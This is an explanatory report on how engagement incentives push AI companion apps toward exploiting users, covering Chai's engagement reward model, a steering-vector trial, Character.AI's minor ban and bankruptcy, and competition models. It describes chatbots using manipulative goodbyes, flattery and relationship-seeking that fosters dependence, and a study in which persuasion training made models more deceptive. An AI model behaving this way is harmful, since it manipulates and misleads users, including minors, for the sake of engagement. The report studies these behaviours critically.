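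Companies could lose much more by removing this habit than by making goodbyes honest, because the habit affects every message. It is also harder to say which questions users would want removed. The man felt better because the character had asked him about his feelings.

Chai's early experiments show how much an app can gain by training for longer conversations. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company trained a reward model to predict which replies would keep a user engaged. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote back. The chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

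Chai compared this system with the same chatbot without the reward model. With the reward model, conversations were up to 70% longer, and retention was more than 30% higher in groups of at least 10,000 new users followed for 30 days. Removing the reward model would therefore have shortened conversations by up to 41% and reduced the number of retained users by at least 23%.

Neither figure is a performance penalty, because the unscored chatbot wasn't designed to serve reflective preferences. It was a small model fine-tuned on novels, and the reward model probably removed many dull or confused replies that users didn't want anyway. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk for longer when they find the replies captivating, just as the party host makes an inference from how the guest eats the potato chips. A better comparison would be between the chatbot trained on conversation length and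 one trained on what users thought of the conversation a day later.

Training that rewards a reply only when the user writes back could produce manipulative goodbyes without anyone asking for them, because "Good night" would score badly and "Before you go..." would score well. Rewarding heart emojis, by contrast, made Meta's chatbot say goodbye too often. Chai had the lowest share of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that used them in 2025, so its early training for longer conversations evidently didn't make its later characters unusually likely to use them.

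### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Companion apps may also keep users by making them feel attached. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by varying how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to bond with it. They used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthens the push.

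The researchers created five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, with multipliers from −1 to +1. The chatbot was cold and formal at −1, while at +1 it joked, expressed emotion and claimed to have had human experiences. Between April and June 2025, 1,996 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half, chosen at random, talked about personal and emotional matters, and the rest about British policy.

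The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two that avoided a relationship. The differences are in points on a 100-point scale, except for the health measures.

| Measure | Effect of relationship-seeking | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant effect | Little change |
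| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Sadness rose, slightly faster with relationship-seeking |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Feeling fell, slightly faster with relationship-seeking |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier intentions |
| Emotional and social health | No significant effect | Compared at the end, allowing for earlier health |

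A warmth multiplier of +0.5 produced the highest engagement, attachment and desire for future companionship, while the strongest version put some people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a multiplier of about 0.28. On this estimate, a company could increase a typical chatbot's appeal by making it somewhat more relationship-seeking, but would lose some of that appeal if it went much further.

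A short test would also exaggerate the benefit, because people grew less impressed by the relationship-seeking versions over time and came to like the reserved ones more. If both trends had continued at the same pace, the remaining difference in engagement would have disappeared in just over two more weeks.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from something, from wanting, the urge to continue with it. For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that this pattern would appear in one extra person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a reserved one. The estimate rose to one extra person in every 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot to political conversations with a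 reserved one.

This pattern is close to exploitation, because people seek out something that gives them less and less pleasure and no measurable benefit to their health. But the evidence that people wanted the conversations is weak. It comes from a single question about whether they felt sad that the week's conversations were over, and reported sadness rose mainly in the last week, when the study was about to end. People can feel sad that something is ending without being dependent on it.

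At the end, participants could also take a little time to say goodbye to the chatbot or simply finish, and 44% said goodbye. The share was highest for the moderately relationship-seeking version. But the relationship-seeking versions as a group did not differ significantly from the reserved ones, partly because many users of the coldest version also said goodbye.

The trial can't show how much use a company would lose by offering a more reserved companion. Participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, and they dropped out at similar rates whichever chatbot they had. Their intentions suggest the company would lose something, but don't show how many conversations or subscribers it would lose.

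### A year of using Character.AI

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, who had chosen the app themselves, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later.

People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. Those who used them more at that point reported lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for much of the link. The associations were small. A user whose initial intensity was one standard deviation higher had later wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower through this continued use.

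The study is correlational, so it can't show that companions made anyone unhappy. Someone whose friends have moved away may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, all because of the move. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the timing gives little evidence about which caused which. Initial use had no significant direct link with later wellbeing. Of the original participants, 63% did not return, mostly because they were no longer active on the recruitment site. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for differences they could observe, but the people who dropped out may have differed in other ways.

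About a quarter of the people who returned to the survey had stopped using chatbots. Those who had used Character.AI most intensively at the start were the most likely to continue, but people who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than the others.

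## Character.AI after it stopped minors from chatting

In November 2025 Character.AI, whose users answered that survey, stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Less than a year later, its maker, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy. The bankruptcy is weak evidence that giving up its youngest users ruined the company, because it was already spending about four times its revenue on computing alone before the ban, and its revenue peaked nine months after the ban.

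### A young audience

On Character.AI, people chat with fictional AI characters. The app is free, but extras such as voice calls cost $9.99 a month. In 2025 its then chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it had 20 million monthly users, who chatted for an average of 80 minutes a day. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares those 80 minutes with 95 for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram.

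Most users belonged to Generation Z or were younger, but that doesn't show how many were minors, because the oldest members of Generation Z were in their late twenties. The company's records are more specific but less trustworthy. By March 2025 Americans had created 21.6 million accounts, and about 2.1 million, or one in ten, were listed with an age under 18. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general think the company recorded many other minors as adults because it did not check ages adequately between 2022 and 2025.

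### The lawsuits and the ban

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024. His family's lawsuit alleged that a Character.AI chatbot drew him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Several states then began investigating the company. A second complaint, filed in Texas that December, also named the company's founders and Google, according to *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026).

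According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would limit under-18s to two hours of conversation a day and lower the limit until a full ban began on 25 November. In January 2026 it settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, and Kentucky sued it the same month.

The states say that the ban covers only users whom the company correctly identifies as minors, that teenagers can get around it, and that it does not apply to a feature called Stories. Any loss of users after November 2025 may therefore understate what the company would have lost by excluding every minor.

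Character.AI stopped minors from chatting instead of making the chats less exploitative, so even a perfect measurement of what it lost would not give the performance penalty of refusing to exploit them. Suppose a 16-year-old chats for 80 minutes a day but would, on reflection, prefer 30. An app that respected her wishes would lose 50 minutes, or 62.5% of her use. The ban removes all 80, including the 30 she would want to keep.

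### Users before and after

The best later figures come from a sworn declaration by Colin Adams, the chief executive who took the company through bankruptcy. He put monthly users at about 12 million and average use at about 120 minutes a day, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* puts annualised revenue in mid-2025, before the ban, at about $30 million, or $2.5 million a month.

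The last column of the table shows the penalty the formula gives if B is the earlier figure and R is the later one.

| Measure | 2025, before the ban | Adams's declaration | Apparent penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | 20 million | 12 million | 40% |
| Minutes per user per day | 80 | 120 | −50% |
| Total minutes per day | 1.6 billion | 1.44 billion | 10% |
| Monthly revenue | About $2.5 million | $5.3 million (August 2026) | −112% |

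The company seems to have lost 40% of its users and a tenth of their time, but none of its revenue. These figures don't isolate the effect of stopping minors from chatting, because no comparison group kept the old rules under otherwise identical conditions.

The user numbers are also uncertain. Adams did not say whether he counted users before or after the ban. Elsewhere in the declaration he wrote of "tens of millions of users", and another filing gives 163 million current and past users. Kentucky Attorney General (2026) gave a figure of more than 20 million monthly users in January, after the ban, but that figure may be an older one repeated. The total minutes are even less certain, because the two averages may cover only people who opened the app on a given day.

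If the 12 million was counted after the ban, and the ban caused the whole fall, at least 40% of users must have been minors, four times the share of American accounts with a declared age under 18. This is possible, since many teenagers may have lied about their age, but adults probably left too.

The averages suggest the same. If the 12 million remaining users had always averaged 120 minutes a day, the 8 million who left must have averaged only 20 minutes for the overall average to be 80. People who leave an app may well be its lightest users, but the teenagers in the lawsuits seem to have chatted for longer than that. Either the remaining users began chatting for longer or the company calculated the two averages differently.

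### Why the company was losing money

Character.AI spent far more on running its chatbots than it earned from users. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) takes the computing costs from the news site 404 Media's report on the declaration. The 2026 monthly average below is the $56.1 million the company spent from January to August, divided by eight.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
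|---|---|---|---|
| Average computing cost per month | $13.8 million | $10 million | $7 million |
| Revenue in one month of the period | $0.6 million (January, subscriptions only) | About $2.5 million (mid-year) | $5.3 million (August) |

The $5.3 million was the company's highest monthly revenue ever. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million, also a record, and advertising brought in $2.5 million. The total would have covered only about half of the company's average monthly computing costs in 2025, and its monthly revenue in mid-2025 would have covered a quarter.

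In 2025, Character.AI spent an average of about 50 cents a month on computing for each of its 20 million users and took in about 12 cents in revenue. On these averages, it saved money whenever a typical user left. Teenagers were probably less likely than adults to pay $9.99 a month, so the ban may have reduced the company's losses. The averages are only a guide, because some computing costs would not have fallen with the number of users.

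### Why the ban does not explain the bankruptcy

By August 2026 the company was still losing $8–9 million a month, which it described as an improvement. For the ban to account for this loss, minors would have had to bring in another $8–9 million a month, even if their conversations had cost the company nothing to serve. That is more than three times what all of the app's users were bringing in before the ban.

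Character.AI's financial trouble began before it stopped minors from chatting. Adams wrote that "at all times, Character has struggled with profitability". The company was considering a sale or new funding in about August 2025, about two months before it announced the ban.

Nor does record revenue after the ban show that the ban cost nothing, because the company was changing several other things that affect revenue or use:

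- It launched advertising inside the app in mid-2025 and agreed a new revenue-sharing deal with an advertising provider in March 2026.
- It introduced in-app purchases in early 2026 and spent more on marketing.
- It moved its chatbots to cheaper processors and stopped building its own models from scratch, adapting models that other companies had released for anyone to download.
- It cut staff, and many other employees quit because they doubted that the company would survive.

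Advertising raised revenue but may have driven users away. Cheaper models may have done the same if they made the characters duller. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) says the company "enshittified" its product, meaning that it made the app worse for users to improve its own finances. If he is right, part of the fall in users may have come from the company's attempts to improve its finances at their expense, rather than from a performance penalty for refusing to exploit them.

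The company could have learnt more by comparing 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds. Both groups had the same adverts and models, but only the younger group could no longer chat. If the company knew users' real ages, any sudden difference in use or spending at 18 would mostly be due to the ban.

### Did exploitation cause the bankruptcy?

The opposite explanation is that the company failed because it had exploited young users for years. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company itself blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". On this view, the engagement it gained from teenagers before 2025 later cost it legal fees and settlements.

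Legal fees can't have caused most of the losses, however. In August 2026 the company took in $5.3 million and lost $8–9 million, so its total costs were roughly $14 million. Computing and staff had averaged about $9.5 million a month since January, which leaves $4–5 million for everything else, including lawyers, marketing and any settlement payments. Even if all of that went to legal problems, the company would still have lost about $4 million that month without them. This is consistent with Koebler's account of the filings, in which the company says that legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that its business was unsustainable anyway.

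Lawsuits could still have been decisive by scaring off investors. Many AI companies lose money and survive on outside funding, and Character Technologies itself raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. Rijo, citing the declaration, reports that lawsuits and regulators later deterred investors. The timing fits, because the company was looking for money after the first lawsuits but before the ban. But its losses also gave investors a reason to stay away, and outsiders can't tell whether they would have funded it without the lawsuits.

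It is also unclear how much of the legal trouble came from exploitation. The claim that a chatbot made a boy emotionally dependent on it comes close to the definition of exploitation. But the states also objected to characters that posed as doctors, to sexual and violent content, and to weak age checks. The company could have fixed all of these without making its characters easier to leave. It settled the families' lawsuits, so no jury in those cases decided whether the app's design had caused the harm.

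### The sale

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company warned it would shut the app down if nobody offered to keep it running.

Character.ai's blog post *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, with an offer of more than $32 million. Of this, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The bidder, a new company backed by a New York investment firm, had opened with a bid of $10 million. Disney separately won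 a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

The winning bid for the app equals about six months of revenue at the August rate. In 2025, PYMNTS calculated that a $1 billion valuation would be 33 times annual revenue. Old lawsuits probably explain little of the low price, because *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that the company sought to sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows. A buyer would still have to cover the monthly losses and satisfy regulators.

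The price doesn't show what minors were worth either. The company says no under-18 accounts will pass to the buyer, and nobody made a second bid that included them for comparison. Some minors' accounts may be sold anyway if the company recorded their owners as adults. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale over the privacy of children's conversations.

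The company says the buyer is committed to its safety standards. The states had warned in October that the ban was voluntary and a new owner could reverse it at any time, so they asked for restrictions on minors' open-ended chats as a condition of any sale.

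## How the penalty becomes competitive pressure

Suppose two companion apps each gain 100,000 users a month. One flatters its users and keeps 80% of them each month, while the other is honest and keeps 76%. Each app stops growing once as many people leave as join, so the flattering app settles at 500,000 users (100,000/0.20) and the honest one at about 417,000 (100,000/0.24). A 5% penalty on monthly retention becomes a 17% penalty on the number of users.

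Retention compounds because a user who stays this month can stay again next month, so the gap in size between the two apps is larger when users are more loyal. If the flattering app kept 95% of its users each month and the honest app's retention were again 5% lower, the honest app would end up 49% smaller. If the flattering app kept only 40%, the honest app would end up 3% smaller.

The gap also takes time to appear. An app with 500,000 users that switched from flattery to honesty would have 4% fewer users after one month, 9% fewer after three months and 16% fewer after a year.

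The example assumes that all users are equally likely to leave and that both apps gain new users at the same rate. If a reputation for honesty brought the second app 120,000 new users a month instead of 100,000, it would catch up.

### How a lead can grow

A company can spend the revenue from extra users on attracting more users. Suppose each app pays for marketing that brings in one new user a month for every ten it already has. The flattering app then settles at 1 million users and the honest one at about 714,000, or 29% fewer. Investors can also widen the gap by putting more money into the faster-growing company. This may help explain why OpenAI declared an internal alert about growth while ChatGPT was still growing.

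The flattering app would also collect more conversations and ratings to train on, but this advantage is probably modest between companies of similar size. If a reward model's errors shrink with the square root of the number of ratings, as sampling errors do, a company with 17% fewer ratings would have errors about 10% larger. Extra ratings from people who enjoy flattery may also teach the company mainly how to flatter.

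More users help a company only if they bring in more money than they cost, or if investors expect that they eventually will. Character.AI had 20 million users in 2025 and lost money on the average user.

### Why exposing a rival may win no customers

An honest company could tell people how its rivals exploit them. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why this can fail even when advertising is free and everyone understands the ads. In their example, a hotel room costs Hilton $100 to provide. Guests think only about the room price when they book, but then spend $20 on extras such as parking and room service, which are assumed for simplicity to cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes the advertised room price down to $80, and the $20 from extras lets Hilton break even.

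A rival called Transparent charges $100 for a room, includes the extras and warns Hilton's guests about the $20 Hilton charges for them. But a guest who heeds the warning can pay Hilton's $80 room rate and avoid the extras, for example by taking a taxi instead of parking a car. If this causes her $10 worth of trouble, her stay costs her $90 in total, so she has no reason to switch. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Educating customers makes them less profitable to every company, so no company wants to do it.

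The informed guest gets a bargain only because other guests overpay. If fewer guests are unaware of the extras, Hilton has to advertise a higher price to cover its costs:

| Guests unaware of the extras | Advertised price | Total for an unaware guest | Total for an informed guest, including trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | $90 |
| 80% | $84 | $104 | $94 |
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $100 |
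| 40% | $92 | $112 | $102 |

Transparent attracts nobody while more than half of guests are unaware of the extras. When fewer than half are unaware, informed guests prefer to pay Transparent's $100, and hiding the extras stops being profitable. The threshold is the trouble of avoiding the extras, valued here at $10, divided by their $20 price. It rises if guests learn from experience. For example, if an unaware guest pays for the extras on three stays and avoids them on a fourth, the threshold becomes two-thirds.

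The same logic could protect the practice of charging for forgotten AI subscriptions. Suppose a company spends $25 a month on each subscriber who uses the service and nothing on each subscriber who has forgotten it. If one subscriber in five has forgotten, the company breaks even at $20 a month. A rival that cancels dormant subscriptions has to charge $25 to break even. Even a user who knows all this will choose the $20 subscription and set herself a reminder.

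Flattery fits the model less well, because a user who dislikes it doesn't usually get a discount paid for by those who enjoy it. But she can tell her current chatbot to be blunt, which is easier than switching to another, so an honest company that paid to warn her about flattery might gain nothing from the warning.

AI assistants could weaken this kind of exploitation by helping people avoid hidden charges. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which half of the customers received an assistant that could cancel an unwanted add-on. In theory, sellers who lose these fees should raise the daily rate, which makes people without assistants worse off. A forecast based on the simulated customers' behaviour put that cost at $3.60 a day. Across 30 simulated markets, the average cost was only $0.40 and statistically indistinguishable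 from zero, because sellers also cut their fees. People with assistants saved $8.70 a day, compared with the $13.70 they would have saved if sellers had not reacted.

Language models played both the sellers and the customers. The simulated customers read the small print on 82.5% of days, but in tracking studies at most about 1% of real shoppers opened a licence agreement. So sellers facing real customers might keep their hidden fees for longer.

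### Competing for the same hour

The companies in Gabaix and Laibson's model compete for money, while those in *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) give their services away and compete for users' time. In the second model, a more addictive app is less worth having, but once someone has it, each extra minute on it is more rewarding. Habit could cause this if users need more and more time on an app to feel as satisfied as before. Users in the model foresee these effects when they decide which apps to join, and after joining they divide their time according to what is most rewarding at the moment.

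Suppose a user has one hour free each evening and will spend it all on apps. If there is only one app, it gets the whole hour anyway, so its maker has no reason to make it addictive. If there are two, each company can take minutes from the other. One formula that the economists use puts her benefit from an app at 1 − e^−(a − d), where a is the hours she spends on it and d is how addictive it is. Multiplying by 100 gives these results:

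| Market | Addictiveness d | Minutes on each app | User's total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One app | 0 | 60 | 63 |
| Two competing apps | 0.17 | 30 | 56 |
| Two apps, neither addictive | 0 | 30 | 79 |

The competing companies make their apps more addictive until the user would be equally happy to drop one and spend the hour on the other. She ends up worse off than with a single app, and neither company gains, because they still split her hour equally. If just one company removed its addictive features, it would get 25 minutes instead of 30, a penalty of 17%. The penalty would be zero if both companies removed them.

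Competition has the opposite effect when users have plenty of spare time. A single company can then keep users online longer by making its app more addictive, and it stops only when they are about to delete the app. A rival gives users an alternative, so competing companies make their apps no more addictive than a single company would, and sometimes less. For AI companions, the effect of competition therefore depends largely on whether the extra time users spend on them comes from other apps or from sleep.

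The number of apps people use also matters. Ichihashi and Kim find that if each person could join only one of several competing apps, companies would remove all addictive features to be chosen. Someone may settle on a single AI assistant, but her companion app still competes with TikTok for her time in the evening.

Companies can also respond to an addictive rival in ways that users welcome. According to *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, Instagram may show fewer adverts when a competitor becomes more addictive. The cut can be large enough, despite the lost profit, that people use Instagram more than they did before.

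### What could favour an honest company

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, users foresee how an app will affect them, so companies must limit addictiveness to attract them. Some real customers show similar foresight. Many newspaper readers turned down a trial that renewed automatically because they knew they might forget to cancel. An AI company could similarly benefit from a reputation for chatbots that are easy to leave.

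But people have to notice the difference between companies before they can reward it. Readers could see the newspaper's renewal terms before they signed up. Someone choosing a chatbot can't easily see how often it will agree with her when she is wrong, and in the experiments on quarrels, people often judged a flattering chatbot to be objective. Independent tests of sycophancy could help honest companies by letting people compare chatbots before they choose one.

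Business customers are a more promising source of pressure against flattery. When an employer buys an assistant for its accountants, they enjoy the praise, but the employer loses money if the assistant approves a mistaken forecast. But employers may judge an assistant by how often staff use it, which would bring back some of the incentive to flatter. An AI company can also sell a blunt version to businesses and a flattering one to everyone else.

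### When competing AI providers serve their users

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves a more optimistic result about competing AI companies. In the model, companies want to influence what users decide, as a drug maker might want its medical chatbot to steer doctors towards its own products. Each company can offer every user a different chatbot, and each user picks the company that serves her best. Under certain conditions, every user does nearly as well as she would with a chatbot built entirely around her interests.

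The central condition is that the companies' biases roughly cancel out. Suppose two companies sell competing drugs, and each has a chatbot that advises a doctor. Both companies want her to prescribe the right drug, but each also gets an extra benefit when she prescribes its own. The average of the two extra benefits is the same whichever drug she chooses, so averaging the companies' interests leaves only their shared interest in the right choice. If both chatbots were advising her badly, at least one company would therefore gain by advising her well, and she would switch to its chatbot.

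More precisely, the researchers require two things. A company's overall interest must be close to a sum of separate interests in what each user does. And for each user, some weighted combination of the companies' interests in her decision, with no negative weights, must be close to her own. In any equilibrium, meaning that no company can do better by changing only its own chatbots, her expected result is then at least

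U* − 2ε_U − 2με_P

U* is what she would get from a perfectly aligned chatbot that had only the information all the relevant companies have. The errors ε_U and ε_P measure how far the market is from meeting the conditions on users and on companies, respectively. The weight μ is larger when companies care less about her decisions. If U* is 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, ε_U is 0.02, ε_P is 0.01 and μ is 1, she is guaranteed at least 0.84.

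This guarantee is weaker when all the companies have the same bias. If every company gains when a user renews a subscription she doesn't need, no weighting of their interests removes that shared gain. If the gain is worth 0.3 on the same scale, the guarantee can fall by 0.3. The companies' common interest in engagement could cause the same problem, but the model fixes the number of rounds in each conversation, so it leaves out any incentive to prolong them.

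The theorem also assumes that users choose the best company, ask the best questions and act correctly on the answers. Exploitation depends on users failing to do these things, so the theorem shows how competition can correct companies' conflicting aims, but not how it can protect users from their own mistakes.

Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, show how such lapses can matter even when an assistant is accurate. Their shopping assistant correctly picks the two best products for each customer and lets her choose between them. But customers give too much weight to whichever feature stands out. Some switch from the best product to a cheaper one because the new comparison draws their attention to price, and they lose more in quality than they save. These customers end up worse off than they would have been without the assistant, even though the best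 product has also become cheaper.

The theorem also requires personalisation. Collina and colleagues construct a market in which each of two companies must serve the same two users with a single chatbot. Each company wants one user to be well informed but cares more about keeping the other ignorant. Since it can't inform one without informing both, neither chatbot provides useful information, and the users can end up with a result near zero when a near-perfect one was possible. The researchers recover a guarantee under some further assumptions and a stronger condition, that each company's interests are a combination of its users' interests.

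The researchers also checked how well the conditions fit survey data, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the companies. The condition for personalised chatbots held approximately, and more closely when there were more models to combine. But the researchers only compared the models' opinions with people's. They did not examine what AI companies gain financially from users' decisions, which determines whether the companies' biases cancel.

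### Training a model to win an audience

Competition could make AI models more deceptive without anyone intending it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news events that would win over an audience. GPT-4o mini simulated the audience by playing 20 people with different life stories, who each chose between two texts. Training then made the models write more like the winning texts, although they were still instructed to be truthful.

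The table shows results from a version of the training that also taught the models to predict what the audience thought of each text. The first column of figures is the share of contests the trained model won against the untrained one, where 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged which texts misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Contests won | Deceptive texts before training | Deceptive texts after |
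|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Election statements, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in most cases and nearly tripled among Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts won more often while becoming less deceptive, so winning more often does not always come with more deception.

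El and Zou's summary sounds more dramatic because it reports relative changes and sometimes combines results from different training runs. For example, it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14% rise, from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, comes from the run in the table. The sales figure comes from a run with simpler training. It means that Llama won 56.3% of contests, and misrepresentation in that run rose by 5.7%.

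Deception can explain very little of the gain in sales. If a company used the trained Llama but withheld the additional deceptive pitches, about three in a thousand, and lost all of those contests, it would still win 55.6% of contests instead of 55.9%, a penalty of 0.6%. The same calculation for Qwen's social media posts gives a penalty of at most about 5%. These limits hold only if GPT-4o caught most of the deception. Human reviewers agreed with most of its labels in a sample of 100, but GPT-4o missed some texts that encouraged harmful behaviour.

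A company that refused to train its model for persuasion at all would lose more. Against a rival using the trained Llama, it would win 44.1% of contests with the untrained model, compared with 50% if it also used the trained one, a penalty of 12%. A company under competitive pressure therefore has a strong reason to train for sales, but only a weak one to keep the deception that comes with it. The danger is that it keeps the deception anyway, because it doesn't check for it or because checking costs more than it seems to be worth.

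Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, but they did not buy anything or find out whether the pitch was true. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims, which might reduce the problem.

Deception also rose less consistently with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales pitches still rose by 18% on average, but disinformation in election statements did not change. Both models were small, and neither was tested as a chatbot in a long conversation with a user who might leave.

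### What the company charges for

How strongly competition rewards longer conversations depends on how a company makes money. Suppose each user sends 500 messages a month on the flattering app and 400 on the honest one, and each message costs 2 cents in computing. The table compares three ways of charging when the apps have reached their eventual sizes of 500,000 and 417,000 users.

| Source of revenue | Monthly profit per user, flattering | Monthly profit per user, honest | Total profit, flattering | Total profit, honest |
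|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts worth 3 cents a message | $5 | $4 | $2.5 million | $1.7 million |
| Subscription of $20 a month | $10 | $12 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Payment of 4 cents a message | $10 | $8 | $5 million | $3.3 million |

Under advertising or payment per message, the honest company's profit is a third lower than its competitor's, because it has fewer users and each sends fewer messages. Under a flat subscription, it has fewer subscribers but spends less on each, and in this example the two companies make the same profit. If computing were more expensive, the honest company would earn more than its competitor.

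A flat subscription therefore discourages a company from prolonging conversations, but the company still profits from making people reluctant to cancel. The most profitable customer is someone who feels attached to a character but rarely talks to it. The incentive to prolong conversations can return if the company sells a more expensive plan to heavy users or wants to show investors high usage figures.

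Charging per message rewards a company for heavy use, but the customer sees a cost every time she sends one. When she reflects, that cost gives her a reason to stop that a free app doesn't. A business customer that uses the model in its own product also has a reason to look for cheaper and shorter answers.

Ichihashi and Kim find that companies that charge a flat price and earn nothing from attention remove addictive features completely. Users may still be worse off, because they have to pay. In the earlier example of a user with one free hour, two apps that charged a flat price would each take 15 points of her benefit, leaving her with 48, compared with 56 from two free but addictive apps.

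Advertising can also affect how much a company spends on quality. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) models a platform that can't tell how much each user values its content. When adverts become more profitable, the platform wants to reach more people who value the content little. It then has to offer better terms to everyone else too, which costs it more when the content is better. In one worked example, the platform's most profitable level of quality drops to zero once advertising profits pass a threshold.

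### Rules that bind every rival

A law that applies to all companies can remove the part of the penalty that comes from losing users to less scrupulous rivals. Suppose both companion apps flatter people and have 500,000 users each, and a law then requires both to be honest. Users who would have left for a flattering rival no longer have one to go to, but others still leave because they find honest conversation less appealing. If each group accounts for half of the extra departures, both apps keep 78% of their users each month and settle at about 455,000. The law cuts the penalty from 17% to 9%, and the remaining 9% comes from a fall in total demand.

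Companies may even welcome a rule that limits how addictive their products can be. Ichihashi and Kim show that when addictive features are expensive enough to build, every company would earn more if all of them had to follow such a rule. None would limit addictiveness alone, because the others would take its users' time.

The United States has had such a rule for live-event tickets and short-term lodging since May 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission began requiring sellers to include mandatory fees in advertised prices. This should reduce StubHub's 17% revenue loss from showing full prices, but sellers will still lose sales to people who would not buy a ticket if they saw the full price at the start.

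The rule does not limit how much sellers charge. Huang and Xiao cite research finding that, after an earlier fee regulation, sellers recovered about two-thirds of the lost fee revenue by raising advertised prices. The rule also does not cover optional extras, so Hilton could still advertise an $80 room and earn $20 from parking and room service.

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if the users might otherwise think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

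The law probably changes the performance penalty very little. Character.AI's average user chatted for 80 minutes a day in 2025, so a reminder every three hours would interrupt only unusually heavy use. Legislators also dropped an earlier provision against features that encourage excessive use, such as unpredictable rewards. A company that gives up flattery or manipulative goodbyes can therefore still lose users to a California rival that continues to use these tactics.

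China has gone further, with rules on humanlike AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. According to a translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in continuing emotional interactions with the public in China. *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that companies must limit excessive use, detect emotional distress and step in during a crisis. They also may not generate content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour or provokes extreme emotions. Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that companies are liable if they do not comply.

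A duty to limit excessive use addresses competition for users' time more directly than California's reminders do. Ichihashi and Kim find that companies still compete for shares of a person's time when a cap covers all apps together. A suitable cap on each app stops this competition, because a company that has reached its limit gains nothing from a more addictive design. China's rule puts the duty on each company, so it could have this effect if regulators enforce a strict enough limit.

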